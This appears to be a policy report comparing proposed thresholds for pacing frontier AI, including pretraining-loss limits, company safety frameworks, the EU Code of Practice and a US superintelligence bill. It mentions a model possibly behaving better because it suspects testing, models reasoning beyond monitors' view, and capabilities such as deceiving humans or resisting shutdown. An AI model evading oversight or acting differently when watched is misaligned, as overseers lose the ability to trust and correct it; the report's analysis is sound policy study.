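| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
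| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Under these assumptions, AI does half of the work before overall progress is 25% faster, and about 90% of it by the time the rate of progress has doubled. A reviewer who tracked AI's share of the work would see it rise long before scores clearly departed from their earlier trend.

But the share is easy to inflate. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems, but coding is only part of research. If people still choose every experiment, their work may limit the pace of research more than its share of the hours suggests. METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training is consistent with this. A useful measure would have to weight each task by the time it used to take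 and record separately who makes the main decisions.

Forecasters have begun to extrapolate from such figures. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal data on automation to project that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. A projection like this assumes that the last tenth of the work is no harder to automate than the earlier tenths.

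### Where to set a rate-based trigger

One objection to OpenAI's lagging sign for its Critical level is that it would trigger years late. Suppose the pace of progress rises steadily from twice to five times the 2024 rate over one year, and OpenAI then waits four months to confirm that the fivefold pace has lasted. In those sixteen months, models would improve as much as they would have in 62 months at the 2024 rate. The leading sign, an agent that surpasses human research scientists, could come sooner, but OpenAI attaches no number to it.

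Anterola and colleagues, who proposed the common floors for cyberattacks and biological weapons, would also base their floor for AI research on the rate of progress. If that floor were a doubling of the rate, the verdict would again depend on who bears the burden of proof, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above 2.

The rule would also have to specify whose progress counts. A company that adopts a rival's training method can double its own pace while it catches up, without advancing the world's most capable AI. A company that was already improving quickly before the baseline period began could automate much of its research and still show a modest ratio. Reviewers could reduce both errors by tracking each company's level of capability as well as its rate of progress, and by fixing the baseline years for all companies before anyone calculates the result.

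## Pretraining loss as a proposed common limit

Reviewers need a common scale to compare capability across companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models, though AI companies rarely share such figures.

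### How the measure works

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. Suppose a test text reads "The soup is very hot" and the model has seen the first three words. It gives "very" a probability of 1/2. After seeing "very", it gives "hot" a probability of 1/8. The penalty for each word is the natural logarithm of its probability with the sign reversed, which is 0.69 for "very" and 2.08 for "hot". The loss is the average penalty, 1.39. For a text of n tokens,

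loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 4, so the model did as well as if it had chosen blindly among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Since the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, OpenAI also calls the loss "log-perplexity".

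OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

OpenAI may be close to that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

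### The proposal and its admitted weaknesses

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would train no model beyond the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit and milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He doesn't give a figure for the first limit.

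The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), summarises his reasons for choosing loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than ordinary tests, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

Another advantage of loss over training computation is that it reflects better training methods, which lower the loss even when computation stays the same. Several American laws use training computation to decide which models to regulate. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than the California and New York threshold of 10^26 operations, although some of them were the most capable models available.

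Pachocki names four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- It is difficult to compare losses between companies.
- A loss figure has no direct link to tests that would tell a developer what to do.
- The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, meaning the lowest loss that any model could reach. It must be above zero, because some text is unpredictable.

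### Which model a loss limit would have stopped

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks to using it as a limit, above all that it does not account for reinforcement learning. As evidence, he compares the losses of older OpenAI models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's general capability index.

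| Model | Loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A limit strict enough to stop o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5, and it would have had to fall between 0.902 and 0.904 to allow GPT-4o. No limit could have separated GPT-4o from o1. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

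Loss tracks scores more closely for the Claude models released since June 2026. Across Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, every fall in loss came with a higher score. But a larger fall did not always bring a larger gain. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, while between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.006 and the score rose by 2 points. A reviewer could have used loss to rank these models, but not to estimate how much more capable each one was.

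In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a year under a loss limit would bring about six months' worth of progress (four to nine months). Ivanov is unsure that this rate would hold, especially once developers had no other way to improve their models.

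### Manipulating the figure

Developers usually want good scores, but a limit on pretraining loss would give them a reason to want bad ones. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text.

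Smaller distortions would be enough. A developer could alter a model to give every correct token 10% less probability and put the difference on a meaningless symbol. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and the developer could remove the symbol before selling the model.

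An auditor who read the code would notice that trick. Kaplan's examples are harder to police because a developer might have honest reasons for them. They include changing how training winds down and training the model partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it. To get a lower score on a general capability test, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

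Larsen and colleagues would have auditors inspect the training methods and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out hidden ability. They expect auditors to catch blatant cheating and developers to tighten the rule over time, but accept that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

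### Different data and different units

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, because each company uses its own test data and units. The losses of 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased model and 0.237 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 therefore don't show that Fable is the better predictor.

Part of the problem is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "monitor" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the word the same total probability, but the second model's loss per token is only 0.69. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic's models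 much closer to any fixed limit.

This is one of the easier objections to answer. Reviewers can divide the total penalty by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and the choice of text may matter less than it seems, since Ivanov got similar results with program code, web pages and miscellaneous training data. But the third party would need to keep the text secret, or developers could leave similar material out of training to keep their losses high.

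The published curves may not be fully reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of its curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI more dangerous, because developers would put smaller, cheaper pretrained models through much heavier reinforcement learning. If a training task rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training strengthens that behaviour, and Anthropic has thousands of training tasks to check. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed tasks to some recent incidents.

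In support, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretrained base, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. Kaplan calls these results preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved better. And the audit compares bases of different strength, while his argument is about applying more reinforcement learning to the same base.

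OpenAI has the opposite worry because, as loss falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has published a test that compares the two dangers.

A more basic difficulty, according to Larsen and colleagues, is that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build still smarter ones despite the limit on pretraining loss.

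### Advances that accumulate behind a limit

A limit on training doesn't stop research into training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's point that laboratories could use the wait to find better ones. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused advances an "overhang". A rival could steal these advances, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended.

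Suppose developers hold their published loss at 0.70 for a year while their methods keep improving at the recent pace, which lowers the achievable loss by 0.156 a year. The first model they train afterwards could reach about 0.54, unless the floor on loss is higher than that. That drop would be about as large as the one from GPT-4 to the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A reviewer who watched only the published loss would see a constant distance to the next limit, even though the time needed to cover it was shrinking every month.

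Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI has this effect. For instance, a company that moves its chips from research to other work can move them back. They argue that unused advances make a limit harmful only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the delay, and that developers can reduce the burst by lifting the limit gradually. They would still prefer a rule that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

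They judge Pachocki's proposal good but incomplete, and weaker than some alternatives. They would still support it as it stands if a reasonable third party applied it, because further limits can be added to an imperfect shared standard later. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the general ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

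### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law against full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Models already do part of this work, so the law has to set a limit somewhere short of full recursive self-improvement.

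Amodei would set the limit as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that this version exempts safety and security work.

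The waiting period applies to the finished model, so unlike a loss limit, it allows training to continue and covers gains from reinforcement learning. It also doesn't require estimating how far away full self-improvement is. Someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. Kaplan suggests combining his set of measures with the waiting period.

The delay may be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that waiting 14 days would postpone it by about two weeks. Both figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if the most dangerous stage took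 six more generations of models, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

### From a general score to one prohibited ability

Loss is an average over all the test text, so a large change in one narrow skill can have almost no effect on it. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from passages about growing viruses. If a new model's loss on those passages fell from 2 to 1, its overall loss would fall by 0.00001, too little to show in the three decimal places that the companies publish. The overall loss could also fall a lot because a model became better at ordinary programming.

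Reviewers could try to calibrate the scale by recording the loss at which each dangerous ability first appeared, but that record would be a weak basis for prediction. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what to expect between 0.70 and 0.68. The record would also go out of date as reinforcement learning improved, because an ability missing from one model could appear in a later one with the same loss.

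It may be better to leave loss out of the forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on several popular benchmarks directly from the resources used in training. A simple formula fitted the results well, provided training text grew in proportion to model size. This suggests that a reviewer concerned about one ability should test successive models for it, although a formula that works for popular benchmarks may fail for a long cyberattack or laboratory work.

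Loss is more useful for deciding when to run such tests. A developer knows the loss before reinforcement learning begins. If it has fallen unusually far, examiners could prepare new cyber, replication and biology tests and repeat them as training continues. The results would indicate which prohibited ability, if any, the model was approaching.

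## Warning margins in company policies and in law

Since 2023, developers have used a general measure of training to schedule their dangerous-capability tests. They promised to repeat the tests whenever training had grown by a fixed multiple, and to leave some room for growth between tests. In May 2024, 16 companies made a broader promise in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether their models had breached them, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach".

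The Seoul text does not specify a unit for closeness to a threshold. It asks companies to choose their thresholds with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", to explain how they chose them, and to give examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk. A company could therefore report closeness as a test score, a list of missing skills or a one-sentence opinion.

### Margins measured in computation

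Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical margin by requiring tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective computation, and at least every three months. Effective computation is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, a training run of the same size that uses it counts double.

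The policy also set a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests were meant to trigger an alarm while a model was still a factor of six short of the line. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that narrowly avoided the alarm in one test would be tested again before it reached the line.

Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests after any increase of more than twofold. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that refines an already trained model. The company promised an adequate buffer but did not specify its size.

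The time that such a buffer buys depends on how fast effective computation grows. If it grows by a factor g each year, an increase by a factor m takes

months = 12 × ln m ÷ ln g

At ninefold annual growth, Anthropic's example of a normal year, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months. But only a test can show that a model has passed the alarm level. In the worst case, a model passes that level the day after a test, and the developer uses up part of the buffer before the next one. The table shows the shortest warning under different testing schedules. Its last column uses 81-fold annual growth, which Anthropic would count as a doubling in speed.

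| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to use up the sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Shortest warning, tests after each fourfold increase | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Shortest warning, tests after a fourfold increase or three months | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Shortest warning, tests after a fourfold increase or six months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

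At normal growth, the calendar rule provides most of the protection, because three months pass long before effective compute quadruples. If growth is twice as fast, the shortest warning under Anthropic's original schedule falls by more than two-thirds, even though the buffer is still sixfold.

These figures are optimistic in some ways. They assume that tests take no time and that effective computation rises smoothly, whereas it jumps when a developer trains a much larger model. Anthropic's policy therefore required tests during training as well. The figures also assume that dangerous abilities follow effective computation. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, so a multiple calculated from loss would have shown no change, and only the calendar rule would have triggered a new test.

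### What later versions changed

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval between tests to six months. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much results might improve before the next round. The company had finished one set of tests three days late, and it said a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

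At ninefold growth, the longer interval cuts the shortest warning from 6.8 months to 3.8, if the old buffer still applies. The longer interval could still be worthwhile, because a hurried test that understates a model's ability may reduce the warning by more than three months. But an informal forecast is harder to check than a factor of six, because it depends on the judgement of the people who make it. An outsider can calculate whether a developer has left a sixfold gap, at least with access to its training records.

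Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, puts more weight on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every few months. Anthropic explained that models had approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell from its tests whether they had passed them. This happened with its threshold for helping novices with biological weapons. A fixed multiple can't solve that problem, because it sets a distance from the threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is.

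Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold interval in February 2025, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has no fixed multiple either. The growing role of reinforcement learning was a good technical reason to abandon the multiples, but the companies did not replace them with another number.

The independent study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that revisions had made some company commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. It argues that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons.

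### Where current designs place the alarm

Google DeepMind calls its lines "critical capability levels". Its September 2025 framework pairs them with early-warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold meant to trigger when a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for one cyber level without reaching the level itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

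Defined this way, the alert threshold has to move when the pace of progress changes. Suppose a level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, the developer tests every three months, and scores rise by 10 points in that time. The alert threshold should then be 70. If progress doubles in speed, the threshold has to drop to 60, or the developer has to test twice as often. A developer that changed neither could see a model score 69, raise no alarm, and then see it score 89 at the next test.

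In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework with two lines for each danger, a red line that marks intolerable risk and a yellow line that serves as an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. Above the red line, it has to suspend development or release.

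Under this design, a yellow result, which falls between the two lines, changes what the developer may do with the model, whereas Google DeepMind's alert mainly triggers preparation. The drawback is that, with only three colours, a model that has just entered the yellow zone gets the same label as one near the top of it, so a reviewer also needs the underlying scores.

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the scheme to leading models in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, which shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed even an early-warning threshold.

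A fixed yellow line also gives less warning as progress speeds up. If the yellow line is at 60 and the red line is at 80, a model that gains 10 points every three months takes six months to get from yellow to red. Doubling that rate cuts the warning to three months.

### Cheap tests that trigger costly ones

The best tests of a dangerous ability, such as the laboratory trial with novices, are often too slow and expensive to run on every model. Some designs therefore start with cheap tests and require the expensive ones only when a model does well on those.

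Karnofsky (2024) explains the reasoning behind this in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A tripwire capability is one that requires a developer to have strong protections in place or delay the model. In this report's terms it is a line, because the alarm has to come before a model reaches it. He proposes six, including advising a non-expert on a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

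Karnofsky chose tripwires for dangers that would take a long time to protect against and that had a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He sees no need for a tripwire when a quick and cheap measure would remove the danger, because developers can take that measure as soon as the danger seems plausible. A margin is most valuable for slow protections, such as security strong enough to stop an insider from stealing a model's weights.

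Each tripwire comes with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run within about a year. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that passes might still be unable to cause a real catastrophe. But no practical test could then show whether it can, so Karnofsky proposes that developers assume a strong possibility that it can.

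Once test designers have a description of the limit eval, they can look for tasks that are easier to test and that a model must be able to do to pass it. Failing one of these tasks is evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. Karnofsky accepted in 2024 that easy tests were adequate only because models did badly on them, and he expected the tests to lose their value as models improved. This has since happened with written biology tests, on which the best models now outscore experts.

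METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that applies this idea to developers whose models are well behind the best. The developer chooses maximum scores on ordinary benchmarks of general ability and on inexpensive tests of biology, cyberattacks and AI research. METR leaves these limits blank but prints reference scores beside them. On one test of laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. The developer is meant to set its limit well below such scores.

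If a model reaches any of the limits, or if the developer has trained it specially on chemical or biological data, a second set of rules applies. The developer has to run thorough tests with strong elicitation and show which dangerous abilities the model lacks. It has to repeat these tests for any model with at least four times the effective computation of the last one tested, and at least every six months. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it has to halt further frontier development until it can.

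The template also calls for developers to publish two numbers for each danger. The first is an early-warning threshold, a score below which the developer is confident that the model has not reached the line. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model exactly at the line would score. The difference is the margin, in units an outsider can understand. If a developer published 50 and 80, for instance, a reviewer could ask why a 30-point margin was enough and how quickly recent models had gained that many points.

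Until one of its models reaches a limit, the developer would also give an outside auditor its scores every three to six months, along with an estimate of when its models may pass the limits. METR suggests basing these estimates on how scores have risen with training computation.

Cheap tests work well for a company that is catching up, because results from better models already show which scores go with which abilities. They are much less useful to the leading companies, whose models exceeded the 2024 reference scores long ago, so every new model would go straight to the expensive tests.

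### How many company thresholds have numbers

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The frameworks scored especially low on numerical indicators. Eight of the 12 companies received 10% or less on whether they state their danger thresholds as quantities. OpenAI stood out because its threshold for AI self-improvement includes a figure for the pace of progress.

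Companies gave numbers even less often for the protections that a threshold should trigger. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards on released models. Such a target might be that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model into a forbidden answer succeed. Without one, even a well-placed threshold doesn't establish how much protection the developer must have ready when a model reaches it.

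Ten of the 12 also scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. These changes can bring a model closer to causing harm while its test scores stay the same. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks let the companies take rivals' practices into account. Anthropic's, for example, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them. This would change the consequences of crossing the threshold without changing a model's distance from it.

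The grades apply to published promises, and companies may have set numbers elsewhere, such as Anthropic's warning level for its trials of biological protocols. A low grade therefore means that outsiders cannot hold a company to a number in its framework, though its staff may still use one.

The law can discourage companies from setting precise thresholds. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million for violating them, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to prove that a company ignored a threshold score of 60 than that it misjudged a vague phrase such as "meaningful uplift". A company that sets a numerical threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than one that stays vague, unless the law requires every company to set one.

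### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a minimum standard for such documents. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on margins.

Signatories must divide each serious risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, although they may add other criteria, such as its tendency to misbehave or an estimate of the harm. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so when a model reaches the top tier, the developer has to define a higher one.

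The Code allows other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk. It also calls for lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points the developer chooses, such as a date, an amount of training computation or a wider release. Signatories thus have to combine lighter tests with full assessments, much as Karnofsky and METR suggest.

Under the Code, a developer must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for errors in the assessment, such as weak elicitation, and for safeguards that may fail. The Code sets no figure, but a developer could calculate one. Suppose a tier begins at 60% success on a cyber test. The developer expects better tools to add 8 percentage points before its next assessment, and its past tests have understated ability by up to 10 points. It should then treat a model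 that scores 42% as if it had reached the tier, even before allowing for safeguards that may fail.

The Code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on forecasts and surveys made with other developers.

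This duty expresses closeness as an amount of time and lets officials check a developer's past forecasts. If a company forecasts dates by which it thinks it has a 50% chance of reaching the next tier, its models should reach that tier by the forecast date about half the time. If they always do, the company is underestimating its own progress, and officials can correct for this.

The estimates are hard to compare across companies, however, because each company defines its own tiers. A company with five narrow tiers may expect to reach the next one in two months, while a company with two broad tiers expects to take a year, even if their models are equally capable. Under the Code, developers give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risk.

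### A ban that starts at the precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a stricter approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

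Testing for either ability directly would be difficult and possibly dangerous, so the bill also bans systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and says the bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

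Under this bill, a single precursor capability is enough to prohibit a system, whereas company frameworks usually treat one as a reason to test more or add safeguards. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system, even inside a company, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The sponsors argue that gradual measures are too weak for a danger of this size. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. If superintelligence could follow soon after automated research, a ban that began only at superintelligence might come too late to enforce.

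Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their announcement that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People can debate whether doubling the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

The objection is strong, though it depends partly on how a court would read the text. "Automate the process" could mean automating all of AI research, which no company has yet done, or any substantial part of it, which several have. The sponsors' description favours the broader reading. The other traits are also matters of degree. A model that bluffs in a card game deceives humans, and one that edits its own stored instructions modifies its functions, but neither is obviously on the way to superintelligence.

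A ban on the precursors would still need a margin, because developers would need advance warning of the precursors themselves. The bill's only early trigger is crude and takes no account of what a model can do. It would pause work on all systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York.

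The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar released before the full text is somewhat more graded. The new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It would supervise the destruction of a system only if that system were superintelligent. This would give developers a reason to report a precursor early, but the threat of up to 20 years in prison for possessing one would discourage them from looking for it.

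Casar has since suggested a narrower bill aimed at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract Republican support. The new bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, because the September bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

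## Iran's breakout time as a distance that states reviewed

Governments have negotiated a margin before, when the prohibited capability was a nuclear weapon. From 2013 to 2015, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme, which Iran described as peaceful. They measured Iran's distance from a weapon by its breakout time, the number of months it would have needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

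*Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* describes breakout time as a creation of these negotiations. An American official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) called it "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted.

### The amount that counts as one bomb

Fewer than one in a hundred atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Raising this share is called enrichment, and centrifuges do it by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%.

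The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Anthropic used the same burden of proof when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into metal bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
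|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The timeliness goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary are targets for how soon inspectors should notice that material is missing, and they determine how often inspectors visit. The agency based them on the conversion times, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. But the one-month goal is longer than the fastest conversion times, so a state that took material the day after an inspection might finish making it into metal parts before the next one.

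The 2001 glossary also sets error rates in advance. For checks of material accounts, a "high" probability of detection is 90%, a "low" one is 20%, and the probability of a false alarm is usually 5% or less.

### From centrifuges to months

In outline, the published estimates come from a division:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ enrichment capacity per year

Suppose enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes 100 units of work, and a country's centrifuges can do 40 units a year. The country would need two and a half years. But about 90% of the work is done by the time uranium is enriched to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A country that already has enough 20% uranium therefore has about 10 units left to do, which would take about three months.

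Iran was in a similar position in 2013. It was running more than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb. Estimates put its breakout time at two to three months.

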